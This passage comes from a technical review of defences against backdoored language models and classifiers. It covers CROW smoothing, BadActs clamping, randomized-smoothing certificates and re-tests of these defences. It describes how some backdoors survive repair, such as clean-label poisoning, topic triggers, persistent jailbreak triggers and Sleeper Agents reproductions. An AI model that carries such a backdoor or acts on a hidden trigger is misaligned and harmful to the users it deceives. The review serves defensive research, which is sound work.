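For refusal backdoors, the consistency loss lowered the ASR 47 points more than clean fine-tuning did, and the perturbation lowered it by another 20. Helpfulness was only about 0.3 points lower than after clean fine-tuning with the consistency loss and 0.4 lower with CROW, so general damage to the model probably does not explain most of the effect. This is less clear for steering backdoors, where the consistency loss lowered the ASR by a further 14 points but also lowered helpfulness by more than a point.

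This is better evidence for smoothing than the corresponding experiment on image classifiers by Karim and colleagues, where the smoothing term contributed only three points, but it still doesn't establish the mechanism. Min and colleagues don't report how consistent the layers were on triggered prompts after each treatment, so readers can't check whether the surviving backdoors were those where the abrupt changes remained. They also didn't try perturbations in random directions, which would show whether the direction matters.

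Min and colleagues also tried replacing the layer-by-layer loss with a penalty on the difference between the original and perturbed embeddings. The BadNets refusal backdoor stayed at 98%, which they take as support for smoothing every layer. But ε fixes the size of that difference whatever the layers do, so the penalty gives the layers almost nothing to learn. This version is probably closer to clean fine-tuning than to weaker smoothing.

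### The cost in helpfulness

CROW scored lower on MT-Bench than clean fine-tuning in all eight rows of the results table, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Min and colleagues instead emphasise that the repaired models score about as well as the backdoored ones or better. That is true for steering, but the backdoored models there performed poorly. For example, the Llama-2-7B model with the MTBA steering backdoor scored 1.00 on questions without a trigger, so almost any further training on good answers would have improved it.

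For a defender who already plans to fine-tune on clean data, the relevant drawback of smoothing is the score gap between CROW and clean fine-tuning. On Llama-2-7B with steering backdoors, the average was 3.77 with CROW and 5.27 with clean fine-tuning, so CROW achieved less than half of clean fine-tuning's improvement over the undefended 2.51. On the refusal backdoors the gap was much smaller, between 0.2 and 0.6 points, even though CROW used twice the smoothing weight. The steering models may have had more to relearn from the clean examples, and a strong smoothing term may have interfered.

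The paper doesn't give MT-Bench scores for models that never had a backdoor, so a user who smooths a downloaded model as a precaution can't tell from these results how much performance a clean model would lose.

### Choosing the smoothing weight

On CodeLlama-7B, with ε fixed at 0.1, a larger α removed more of the backdoor. The ASR was 4.35% at α = 0.5, 1.61% at 3, 0.87% at 5.5 and zero at 7 and 11. Helpfulness fell from 3.95 at α = 5.5 to 3.50 at 7 and 3.23 at 11. Clean fine-tuning of the same model gave an ASR of 3.07% and a helpfulness of 4.76, so a defender might reasonably prefer it to any of these settings for this backdoor.

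The choice of α matters more for refusal backdoors. Min and colleagues report that the BadNets refusal backdoor on Llama-2-7B still had an ASR of 19.6% at the original α, and increasing α by 1 lowered it to below 3%. They had the trigger, so they could tell that the first repair had failed. A defender without the trigger would see only the helpfulness score, which doesn't show that α is too low.

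A defender also can't know whether to set α to 5.5 or 11 without knowing whether the backdoor produces insults or refusals. Always using 11 would be safer, but the code experiment suggests that it can greatly reduce helpfulness. Min and colleagues list the need to tune α as a limitation and propose methods that adjust it automatically. Such a method would need a signal available without the trigger. The consistency loss on clean examples may not be enough, since a backdoor can leave a model's behaviour on clean inputs unchanged.

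The trade-off also appeared with another measure of smoothness. Min and colleagues converted each hidden representation to a probability distribution and used the KL divergence instead of the cosine. On CodeLlama-7B, a weight of 0.5 gave an ASR of 0.67% and a helpfulness score of 3.73, close to the results with the cosine. A weight of 5.5 removed the backdoor but lowered helpfulness to 3.29.

### Topic triggers and jailbreaks

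Smoothing should have more trouble removing a backdoor whose trigger is the subject of the prompt, because such a trigger is more than a small change to the input. Min and colleagues tested CROW on two backdoors that make a model negative about Joe Biden. It lowered the attack success rate from 38.1% to 0.6% for one and from 89.1% to 3.5% for the other, while helpfulness rose slightly. These results are encouraging, but they don't include a comparison with clean fine-tuning, which may have worked too. The model may also have learned to react to Biden's name rather than to him as a topic. In that case the trigger is just a short string, and a fairer test would refer to him only by his office or his policies.

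CROW had a weaker effect on jailbreaks, which need no backdoor. Min and colleagues applied it to a clean Llama-2-7B and attacked the model with nanoGCG, which searches for a string of tokens that gets the model to answer a harmful request. The attack succeeded on 63% of requests before smoothing, 60% with α = 1, 41.7% with α = 5.5 and 29% with α = 11. If CROW made the model insensitive to small cues in general, the drop should probably have been larger. However, nanoGCG can search for a new string after smoothing, whereas a backdoor's trigger is fixed in advance.

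*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* reports a larger improvement from perturbations with a different aim. Its method shifts the embeddings of a harmful request towards a harmful answer and trains the model to refuse anyway. On Llama-2-7B, this reduced the success rate of a similar token search from 42.5% to 5% on 40 requests. In the smaller Gemma 2B, a version of the method lowered the success rate by 52.5 points with perturbations and by 2.5 points without them. Training on shifted embeddings can therefore protect against attacks that use real text. It may work better when the shift targets the unwanted behaviour itself, but a defender who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't choose that target.

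Smoothing may work especially poorly against backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. In *BackdoorLLM*'s tests, five such backdoors still had an average ASR of 85.6% after CROW. The benchmark's table of defences gives 96.1% for the undefended models, but those values repeat its results for a different behaviour. Its jailbreak results for the undefended models average 84.2%, so CROW may have removed nothing. *BackdoorLLM* suggests that fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training, which would offset any benefit from smoothing.

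### Clamping activations in text classifiers

Text classifiers output a label rather than a written answer, so researchers can check whether a defence restores the correct label. In *BadActs*, Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024) defend such classifiers without changing their weights. They found that a trigger pushes the values of certain neurons outside their range on clean text. Their method moves those values back into range while the model processes an input.

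The defender first runs a small clean dataset through the model and records the outputs of every transformer layer. BERT, the 110-million-parameter model in the main experiments, has 12 layers with 768 neurons each, which gives 9,216 values. The method then learns a lower and an upper limit for every neuron by jointly minimising the width of the ranges and the change that the limits cause in the classifier's scores on clean text.

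If a neuron's normal range is −0.4 to 0.9, BadActs replaces a value of 2.7 with 0.9 and leaves a value of 0.3 unchanged. This operation, called clamping, never increases the distance between two values. In this example, the distance falls from 2.4 to 0.6. Adding a clamp therefore cannot raise a layer's Lipschitz constant, so BadActs makes representations smoother across inputs in a limited sense, though it doesn't penalise steep changes within the normal range.

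Clamping every input reduces accuracy somewhat, so Yi and colleagues add a detector to select which inputs to clamp. It counts how many neurons have values within three standard deviations of their clean average. If the values followed a normal distribution, about 25 of the 9,216 would fall outside that range on an ordinary input. The defender sets the threshold so that the detector flags 20% of clean texts, which is acceptable because clamping usually leaves their labels unchanged. However, the detector makes the whole system less smooth, because two almost identical texts can fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and only one is then clamped.

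The experiments used four datasets, two of reviews, one of hateful posts and one of news articles. Each dataset was tested against four attacks, which used rare words, a fixed sentence, a biblical writing style or a particular sentence structure as the trigger and poisoned 20% of the training data. BadActs lowered the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 23.9%, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 93.1%. AttDef, the better of two rival methods, lowered the average attack success rate only to 71.2%. It deletes words with an unusually strong influence on the prediction.

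After BadActs, the average ASR varied widely by trigger. It was 9.9% for rare words and 15.5% for the fixed sentence, but 35.7% for style and 34.6% for sentence structure. Clamping is still a clear improvement for style and structure triggers, where AttDef left an ASR of about 90% or more because there is no single word to delete.

Part of the remaining ASR is not caused by the backdoor. Rewriting a hateful post in biblical style can make it harder to recognise, and a classifier that had never been attacked labelled 33.8% of the rewritten posts harmless. With BadActs, the backdoored classifier labelled 47.3% harmless, so the backdoor accounts for only about 13.5 points. On SST-2, one of the review sets, the rates were 19.6% for the unattacked classifier and 57.7% for the backdoored one with BadActs, so much of that backdoor still worked.

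Turning the detector off and clamping every input lowered the average ASR only slightly further, to 22.3%, and reduced clean accuracy to 90.7%. Some backdoors therefore survive mainly because of the limits. Clamping can't correct a backdoor that acts through many neurons if each stays within its normal range. BadActs also leaves the backdoor in the weights, so the backdoor still works if someone runs the model without the clamps.

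Yi and colleagues tested an attacker who trains the model to keep its activations on triggered text close to those on clean text. On SST-2, with every input clamped, the share of triggered texts that the model classified correctly fell by 1.4 points for the fixed sentence, 6.1 for rare words, 7.9 for style and 13.6 for sentence structure. The defence remained moderately effective because some neurons stayed far outside their ranges even though the total distance from clean activations had shrunk. The attacker's penalty covered all neurons together, so an attacker who targeted the few neurons outside their ranges might do better.

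## Guarantees from averaging over random noise

The repairs described so far have been tested only against particular attacks, so a different attack might still get past them. Randomized smoothing, which averages predictions over random noise, provably prevents any trigger below a certain size from changing the prediction, whatever the trigger looks like. But the guaranteed sizes are so small that a single white pixel on a black background can exceed them. Guarantees that cover poisoned training data also require a defender to train between a hundred and ten thousand models on that data, so they can't help someone who has only downloaded a finished model.

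### The certified radius

Take a trained classifier and an image x, written as a list of pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The smoothed classifier returns the most common class over many copies of x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability of that class under the noise, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other class. The smoothed prediction then stays the same for every input closer to x than

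R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

R is the certified radius. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because such a variable is below 1.28 about 90% of the time.

The proof uses the worst classifier with these probabilities at x, whose decision boundaries are flat and perpendicular to the attacker's shift. For this classifier, a shift of distance d lowers the top class's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, a shift of 0.3 changes the probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25 at worst. They become equal at a distance of about 0.64, which is the certified radius. The proof needs no assumption about the layers, unlike the Lipschitz argument for CROW.

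Many triggers are larger than that. A 3×3 white patch on a black background changes nine pixels by 1 each, so its length is √9 = 3. A single white pixel has length 1. Adding 0.1 to every pixel of a 28×28 image gives a length of 2.8, so a trigger a person would barely notice can also be too large.

A defender could raise σ, but certifying the patch at the same probabilities would take a σ of 2.3, more than twice the full range from black to white. A more decisive vote would also increase the radius, but sampling soon limits the gain. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same class, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 1.23. A radius of 3 would take about seven billion unanimous votes.

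### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

Averaging over noise works in the same way whether or not anyone can detect the backdoor. For any function with values between 0 and 1, moving the input by a distance d changes its Gaussian average by at most

2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1.

A trigger half as long as σ can change the averaged score by at most 0.20. If the averaged score of the attacker's class is 0.1 on the clean input, it can't exceed 0.3 on the triggered one. For the 3×3 patch and σ = 0.5, the limit is 0.997, which allows almost any change in the score.

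In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues construct backdoors that no efficient test can find, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their Theorem 7.1 shows that averaging over random noise can still neutralise such a backdoor when the model is used, if the trigger is small compared with the noise. The defender doesn't have to find the trigger or change the weights. The guarantee doesn't cover triggers larger than the noise, so the defender has to assume a limit on trigger size in advance.

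Averaging only ensures that the model gives the same answer with and without the trigger, so the averaged model must also be right on the clean input. This requires the classifier to be accurate on noisy images and the true class to stay the same across the range of the noise. A larger σ covers larger triggers but makes both conditions harder to meet.

A large certified radius is not evidence that an input is free of a trigger. In the earlier step-and-plateau example, the boundary is at 1, the clean input at 0.5 and the triggered input at 2. With noise of 0.3, the certified radius is 0.5 at the clean input and 1 at the triggered one. Both guarantees are correct, but neither covers the trigger, which has length 1.5. At the triggered input, the certificate guarantees that changes smaller than 1 will not remove the attacker's answer.

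### Why the training process needs noise too

Researchers developed randomized smoothing for test-time attacks, in which the attacker alters an input to a sound model and the defender can treat the model as fixed. In a backdoor attack, the attacker has also altered the training data and so influenced the model's decision boundaries. By adding noise at test time, the defender can show that a small trigger does not change this particular model's answer, but not that the model would have given the same answer if it had been trained on clean data.

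In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) treat training and prediction as one function that takes the whole labeled training set and a test image and returns the predicted class. They add noise to all of that input, train a classifier on each noisy copy of the data and let the classifiers vote. The randomized smoothing proof then applies to the combined function, however complicated the training is.

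Their test used 100 training images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, with every pixel either black or white. The noise changed each pixel and label with probability 0.1. After training 10,000 small networks, they could guarantee correct answers for 36% of 1,000 test images if the attacker changed at most two values in total, counting pixels and labels in the training set and pixels in the test image.

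A budget of two is too small for even the simplest ordinary backdoor, because an attacker who poisons one image with a one-pixel trigger makes three changes, to one training pixel, one label and one test pixel. The 36% is also less impressive than it seems, because a program that always answers "1" is immune to every attack and right about half the time on this task. Wang and colleagues present their result as showing that certification is possible in theory, and they describe its effectiveness as limited.

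### RAB

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, apply the idea to larger images and use Gaussian noise on the training images. If the attacker adds a pattern δ_i to training image i, the smoothed prediction is guaranteed to stay the same as long as

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The right-hand side is the same radius R as before, but p_A and p_B are now shares of a vote among separately trained models. The left-hand side combines the changes to all the training images. If the attacker adds the same pattern to r images, the guarantee holds only if the pattern's length is below R/√r. For R = 0.64, the length must be below 0.64 if the pattern is in one image, and below 0.064 if it is in 100 images.

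This makes realistic attacks very hard to cover. Suppose an attacker puts the 3×3 patch on 1% of the 60,000 MNIST digits. The combined length of the changes is 3 × √600, or about 73. With σ = 0.5 and 1,000 models, even a unanimous vote certifies a combined length of only 1.23, about a sixtieth of that.

Models trained on noisy images do badly on clean ones, but adding fresh random noise to each test image would weaken the bound. Weber and colleagues instead generate each trained model's test noise from a hash of the model's file, a number fixed by the file's contents, so the noise counts as part of the model. On ImageNette, a set of ordinary photographs in ten classes, this raised certified accuracy at small radii from around 20% to around 80%.

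The main tests used triggers of length 0.1, such as one pixel changed by a tenth of the range from black to white. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained networks on a small share of each dataset, about 60 images for MNIST. The ranges below cover three triggers (one pixel, four pixels and a faint pattern over the whole image), and accuracies are in per cent. The last two columns include only triggered images that fooled an ordinarily trained model.

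| Dataset | Models trained | Ordinary images, standard training | Ordinary images, RAB | Triggered images, RAB | Triggered images, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 92.7–92.9 | 92.6 | 39.6–41.2 | 23.1–24.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 59.4–60.5 | 56.7–56.8 | 42.8–42.9 | 24.1–24.5 |
| ImageNette | 200 | 93.0–94.8 | 91.5–91.8 | 29.9–38.6 | 9.2–15.9 |

RAB reduces ordinary accuracy only slightly. But even with such faint triggers, it misclassified more than half of these triggered images, and the proof covered at most a quarter of them. A defence without guarantees, which clusters the network's activations to find and remove poisoned images, correctly classified 57% to 64% of the triggered MNIST images. RAB did better than that defence on CIFAR-10.

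RAB's guarantee is also narrower than its name suggests. It compares the predictions of two models on the same triggered image, one trained on data with the trigger patterns and one trained on the same data without them. It does not compare the triggered image with the clean one, so it would still hold if the trigger led both models to the same wrong answer. Certified accuracy excludes that case because it also requires the correct answer. Both training sets also keep the attacker's false labels, and Weber and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who changes only labels could still succeed.

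A nearest-neighbour classifier can be certified without training an ensemble. It looks up the most similar training examples and takes a vote among their labels, and the effect of Gaussian noise on that vote can be computed exactly. Certifying one input takes about 2.5 seconds. On a table of email statistics used for spam detection, this method certified 33% to 42% of the triggered examples that had fooled the ordinary classifier. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it certified less than 2%, because comparing raw pixels is a poor way to classify images.

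### Certificates based on differential privacy

Two papers from 2026 cover changes to the training data and the test input together. They also randomise more than the pixel values. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) builds on differential privacy, a limit on how much a random procedure's result can depend on a few records in its data. For datasets X and X′ that differ in those records, and any set B of possible results, it requires

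P(B | X) ≤ e^ε P(B | X′) + δ.

With ε = 0 and δ = 0.1, for example, changing the records can raise the probability of any result by at most ten percentage points. Researchers developed this limit to protect the people whose data a system uses, but it also limits how much a poisoner can change the probability of a result. A procedure satisfies the inequality for many pairs of ε and δ, and its privacy profile gives the smallest δ for each ε. The paper contributes a way to combine the profile of training with the profile of test-time noise into one certificate for both.

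The simplest version splits the training data into N separate parts and trains one model on each. If the attacker alters m examples, at most m of the N models change. The proof treats those models as lost and applies the usual noise argument to the others. If δ_b is the privacy profile of the test-time noise, the combined profile is

m/N + (1 − m/N) δ_b.

In an illustrative example, with numbers that are not from the paper, there are 100 models and two classes, and the correct class gets 95% of the votes under noise. With no altered training examples, the certificate covers triggers up to 1.64σ long. This limit falls to 1.45σ with ten altered examples, 0.42σ with 40, and zero with 45. The altered examples can look like anything, so the method can handle a white patch in the training data, but the certificate covers the same patch in the test image only if its size is within the limit, which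 is proportional to σ.

However, the number of altered examples must be below half the number of models. On CIFAR-10, with 100 models and 50,000 training images, that means fewer than 0.1% of the images. Splitting the training data into more parts raises the limit but leaves each model less data to learn from.

The other version uses DP-SGD, a training method that limits each example's influence. Each step picks a random batch, shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length and adds Gaussian noise to the result. The defender has to train many such models to estimate the vote, although they can be trained in parallel and before the system is deployed. The tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the partition method divided the training data into 100 to 130 parts. The paper presents certified accuracy as curves over the number of altered examples and the size of the trigger, and gives no single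 figure to compare with RAB's.

The paper also corrects an error in the proof of a 2023 certificate for DP-SGD. The limit on an attacker's influence over a gradient step grows with the number of changed examples, but it was treated as constant in that proof. A mathematical guarantee is stronger than an experiment only if the proof is right, and checking it takes expertise that most users of a model lack.

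Both this paper and RAB begin with pretrained networks and certify only the later training. If the pretrained weights contain a backdoor, the certificate does not cover the data that created it, but noise on the test image would still limit the effect of a small trigger.

### Certificates based on f-divergences

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine noise with bagging, or training each model on a small random sample of the data. If the random training sets drawn from clean and poisoned data have similar distributions, the votes of the resulting models must be similar too. The certificate follows from a limit on the f-divergence between the two training-set distributions, which measures how much they differ.

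Bagging helps because most models train on few poisoned images. As an example with invented sizes and a simple divergence, suppose an attacker alters 200 of 10,000 training images, moving each by a distance of 1, and every model trains on 50 images drawn at random. Each sample contains one poisoned image on average, but about 36% of the samples contain none, 37% contain one and 19% contain two.

With noise of σ = 0.5, one poisoned image in a sample can shift the vote by at most 68 percentage points, and two can shift it by at most 84. Weighting these limits by how often each case occurs gives an overall limit of 48 points, so in a two-class problem, a majority above 98% would survive. Without noise, the proof has to allow for a complete change in the vote whenever a sample contains a poisoned image. The overall limit is then 64 points, so even a unanimous vote could be overturned.

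RAB would have to cover all 200 images at once, with a combined length of √200, or about 14. Even if 10,000 models all agreed, σ would have to be at least 4.4, and images with that much noise would be useless for training.

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. In their main backdoor test on the digits 1 and 7, the attacker could move each poisoned image and the test image by a distance of 1 but could not change labels. Their method certified more than 45% of test images with 2% of the training data poisoned, whereas RAB's certificate became trivial beyond 0.5%. However, a classifier that always gave the same answer would be right about half the time and immune to any attack, as in the 2020 experiment on the same two digits.

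In the tests without a trigger in the test image, the benefit of adding noise to the bags disappeared quickly as the attacker's changes grew. On MNIST, the benefit was substantial when the attacker could move each training image by a distance of 1. At a distance of 2, the certificate was nearly the same as the one for bagging alone, which holds for arbitrary changes to the poisoned images. So for a white patch of length 3, random sampling would provide almost all of the training-side protection.

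Adding noise to the labels helped only on two-class tasks. With ten classes, it harmed training more than it strengthened the certificate. On the task of telling the digit 1 from 7, strong noise on both images and labels extended the certificate to attacks on 3.5% of the training set, when the attacker could change labels but not the test image.

Rose and Oprea name the need to train thousands of models as a limitation. This is burdensome but feasible for the small networks in these experiments. For a language model with billions of parameters, almost no defender could manage even a hundred full training runs. The method also does not change an existing model's weights, so it prevents a backdoor from taking effect but does not remove one from a model that already has it.

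### Random edits to text

Gaussian noise can't be added to words, so guarantees for text need another measure of distance. Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, uses the Damerau–Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighbouring items that turns one text into another. If the items are words, adding "I watched this 3D movie" to a review moves it a distance of five, and adding the made-up word "BadMagic" moves it a distance of one. A style trigger that rewrites the whole sentence can move it much further.

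Random edits spread evenly over a long text would rarely touch a one-word trigger. The method therefore searches for the segments where edits are most likely to change the model's output and concentrates its random edits there. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of edits and spends more effort on the promising ones. Software testers use this kind of search, called "fuzzing", to find inputs that break a program.

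The search should make the method more efficient, but it complicates the proof. The standard argument relies on applying the same noise to the clean and the triggered text. If the search selects different segments in the two texts, the noise differs, and a valid guarantee has to account for that.

Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing also adds noise to the model's parameters. This avoids the need for the poisoned training data, so the method is more relevant to downloaded models than RAB is. Its developers report a larger certified radius than earlier methods, and better accuracy and robustness in their experiments.

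Adding noise to parameters can require too much noise because the radius formula applies to weights as it does to pixels, but a model has far more weights than an image has pixels. Suppose poisoning shifted each of the 110 million weights of BERT, the text model in the BadActs experiments, by only 0.0001. The total shift would have length 1.05. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, covering it would take noise of 0.82 on every weight, about 8,000 times the shift in each weight, and the model would stop working. (This calculation is not from the paper.) A useful guarantee of this type has to restrict the noise to a small part of the model or assume that the poisoning changed very little, which a defender can't check without a clean copy for comparison.

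### Averaging the representation itself

All of these certificates cover only the model's final answer. Feature-Space Smoothing, a 2026 method for models that process both images and text, averages the hidden representations that the image encoder produces from many noisy copies of an image. It guarantees a minimum cosine similarity between the averaged representations of a clean image and an altered one, for alterations up to a given length.

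Of the noise-based methods here, this one is closest to representation smoothing in the strict sense, because the averaged representation provably varies slowly with the input. If each representation vector has a length of at most 1, changing the input by a quarter of σ moves the average by at most 0.2. As before, the amount of noise limits how large a trigger the guarantee can usefully cover. The guarantee also does not necessarily extend to the model's output, because a small change in the representation can still change the answer if the rest of the model is sensitive in that direction.

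The Feature-Space Smoothing paper tests its method on images altered at test time to mislead a model without a backdoor, not on backdoored models. The mathematics would apply to a backdoored encoder too, since it holds for any encoder whose vectors have limited length. A small image trigger could then move the averaged representation only slightly. That may not be enough to stop a real backdoor, because the model's later layers may have learned to react to exactly that slight movement, but this is untested.

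## Independent re-tests and attackers who prepare for smoothing

In tests outside its original paper, CROW removed some backdoors but barely weakened others. It cut the average attack success rate from 98% to 16% when the attacker gave the poisoned training examples false labels, but only from 95% to 91% when the labels were correct. It did little against several backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests, and it lowered scores on a general-knowledge test. Some of these failures seem to come from the way the attacker trained the backdoor, while others may come from poor tuning of CROW.

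Most of the researchers behind these tests had an interest in the outcome. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) and *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) each propose a rival defence. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new attack, which looks stronger the more defences it survives. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) had less at stake because *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* compares existing methods. The LoRA-Patch test is also not fully independent, since Yige Li co-wrote both that paper and the original CROW paper.

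### Poisoned examples with correct labels

Attackers can plant a backdoor with false labels, as in BadNets, or with correct ones. In a clean-label attack on a film-review classifier, for example, the attacker adds the trigger only to reviews that really are positive. A person checking the data would find no wrong labels, but the model can still learn to associate the trigger with "positive".

Zeng and colleagues tested CROW against both kinds of poisoning on Llama-3.1-8B. They used news articles, film reviews and harmful requests, and for each they tried a rare word, a natural phrase and a writing style as the trigger. The table gives the average ASR over the three triggers, in per cent. (The averages are calculated here from the individual results.)

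| Task | False labels, no defence | False labels, CROW | Correct labels, no defence | Correct labels, CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 99.6 | 18.6 | 97.5 | 92.3 |
| Film reviews | 100 | 14.4 | 96.3 | 94.3 |
| Harmful requests | 93.5 | 13.9 | 90.7 | 85.2 |

The results for false labels support CROW's original claims, although the ASRs are well above the 5% usually reached in the original paper. The type of trigger mattered surprisingly little. With false labels, CROW left an average ASR of 13.2% for rare words, 15.1% for phrases and 18.6% for style. A style trigger changes the whole text, so the argument that smoothing stops small disturbances doesn't explain CROW's success against it well.

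To find out why correct labels make such a difference, Zeng and colleagues measured how far the attacker's label leads the true label in the model's scores. They compared a clean and a backdoored model, each with and without the trigger. For one backdoor with false labels, the lead was 18.7 points larger in the backdoored model with the trigger than in the clean model without it. Adding the trigger to the clean model accounted for 0.5 of those points, and the poisoned weights alone for almost none. The remaining 18.2 points appeared only when the poisoned weights and the trigger were combined.

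They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a hidden representation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Some features were nearly inactive except when the backdoored model read a triggered text. One averaged 14.1 in that case and at most 0.5 otherwise. Among the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor, 27 to 35 behaved like this when the poisoned texts had false labels, but only 10 to 16 did when the labels were correct. These clean-label backdoors relied more on features that were also active on ordinary text or that the poisoning had changed even without the trigger.

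This fits the idea that CROW works best on backdoors that cause an abrupt internal change. A backdoor that strengthens features already in use may change the representations more gradually, so the consistency loss would have less to correct. However, BEEAR showed nearly the same pattern, with average ASRs of 17% for false labels and 90% for correct ones, and it counters harmful shifts in the embeddings without using a consistency loss. The cause may therefore be something the two defences share, such as training on artificial disturbances that don't resemble a clean-label trigger.

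Correct labels do not defeat every related method, since FT-SAM nearly eliminated a clean-label backdoor in an image classifier.

Zeng and colleagues propose resetting suspicious features to normal values while the model runs. This lowered the ASR to at most 15.4% in most of their clean-label settings, so those backdoors can be suppressed. But the analysis behind the method compares triggered and ordinary inputs in both a backdoored model and a clean one, and CROW's defender has neither the trigger nor the clean model.

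### Topics as triggers

Das and colleagues studied backdoors that make Llama-2-7B-chat biased about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. They assumed the attacker builds and distributes the model and can therefore poison any share of its fine-tuning data. They tested shares of 5%, 33%, 50% and 100%.

Two of their five attacks, CBA and EmbedX, use particular words as triggers. The other three use a topic as the trigger. VPI trains the model on biased answers written with GPT-4, while the other two use answers from the attacked model. One of them uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is ordinary training on example answers, and the other uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The "VPI" backdoor in CROW's original tests used a fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, which made it much easier to treat as a small disturbance.

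They report a negativity score from 0 to 1, assigned by another language model, instead of an ASR. The model without a backdoor scored 0.13. They also measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, where the original model scored 0.46. The table gives averages over all topics and poisoning rates for backdoors meant to make the model negative.

| Attack | Trigger | Negativity, no defence | Negativity, CROW | MMLU, no defence | MMLU, CROW |
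|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Words | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| EmbedX | Words | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| VPI | Topic | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| SFT | Topic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| DPO | Topic | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

CROW failed against VPI but brought SFT and DPO close to the normal score, so a topic trigger alone can't explain the failure. The strength of the backdoor before the repair doesn't explain it either. With 5% of the data poisoned, CROW reduced the score of the DPO backdoor about Biden from 0.61 to 0.20. The corresponding VPI backdoor started lower, at 0.45, but fell only to 0.40.

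One possible explanation is the source of the training answers. SFT and DPO used text from Llama-2 itself, so they may have changed the model in ways that a short repair can easily reverse. VPI's answers came from a stronger model and may have taught Llama-2 something less familiar. Das and colleagues suggest that the quality of this data made VPI more effective, but they didn't test whether it also made the backdoor harder to remove. Training the VPI backdoor again with answers from Llama-2 would help settle this.

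The results for word triggers are also less clear than the averages suggest. These backdoors were weak from the start, only 0.08 or 0.09 above the normal score. CROW removed about three-quarters of CBA's excess negativity but only a third of EmbedX's. On Llama-2-13B, CROW reduced the average from 0.22 to 0.14 for CBA and from 0.21 to the normal score of 0.12 for SFT. The researchers did not test VPI on that model.

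The CROW paper had reported much better results for two backdoors about Biden. The results are hard to compare because an average negativity of 0.40 could mean that every answer is moderately negative or that some are very hostile and others neutral. Still, a score that barely changes after the repair is strong evidence that the backdoor survived.

CleanGen, the defence that relies on a second model during generation, did better overall. Its average negativity was 0.13 or 0.14, and its MMLU accuracy stayed close to the original model's. But the second model was the same Llama-2 model without the backdoor. A defender who has that model could often use it instead, so this comparison favours CleanGen more than a typical deployment would.

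### Firmly embedded backdoors

The VPI results suggest that a backdoor can become harder to remove without becoming more visible. The next table shows the negativity scores for two topics before and after CROW.

| Share of data poisoned | OpenAI, no defence | OpenAI, CROW | Biden, no defence | Biden, CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 33% | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
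| 50% | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 100% | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

For OpenAI, the score before the repair was about the same at every poisoning rate, but the score after the repair rose steadily with the rate. At the highest rates, CROW made the model more negative about OpenAI. In a second version of the VPI attack, with differently written training answers, CROW raised the score for Biden from 0.45 to 0.67 when all the data was poisoned. A defender who saw only the clean performance could not detect this.

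A high poisoning rate alone did not protect a backdoor from CROW. When the SFT attack used only poisoned data, its score for OpenAI was 0.58, higher than VPI's, but CROW reduced it to 0.10. Without ordinary examples, nothing in the training data teaches the model to limit its hostility to one topic, so this SFT backdoor may have been a general change of tone that was easier to reverse.

Zhang and colleagues compared easy and difficult backdoors more directly by applying CROW with the same settings to the same model. All the attacks they tested make a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. On Llama-3.1-8B, CROW lowered the ASR of a conventional backdoor from 95.2% to 7.2%. The ASR of an older attack, which uses a long trigger and was designed to persist through safety training, fell only from 97.1% to 75.5%.

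Ordinary safety training worked better on both. Fine-tuning on 300 clean examples left an ASR of 0% for the conventional backdoor and 14.4% for the long trigger. CROW had only 100 examples, so this doesn't prove that the consistency loss was harmful. But it does show that smoothing isn't always better than a simpler repair, although it was in most of CROW's original tests.

CROW compared better on a reproduction of the backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. On Mistral-7B, the backdoor had an ASR of 93.2%, and ordinary safety training reduced it only to 92.0%. CROW reduced it to 59.5%, so the backdoor still worked on most prompts. BEEAR and a method that prunes 20% of the weights both lowered the ASR to zero. BEEAR's inventors had released this reproduction, so their method may suit it especially well, but that wouldn't explain pruning's result.

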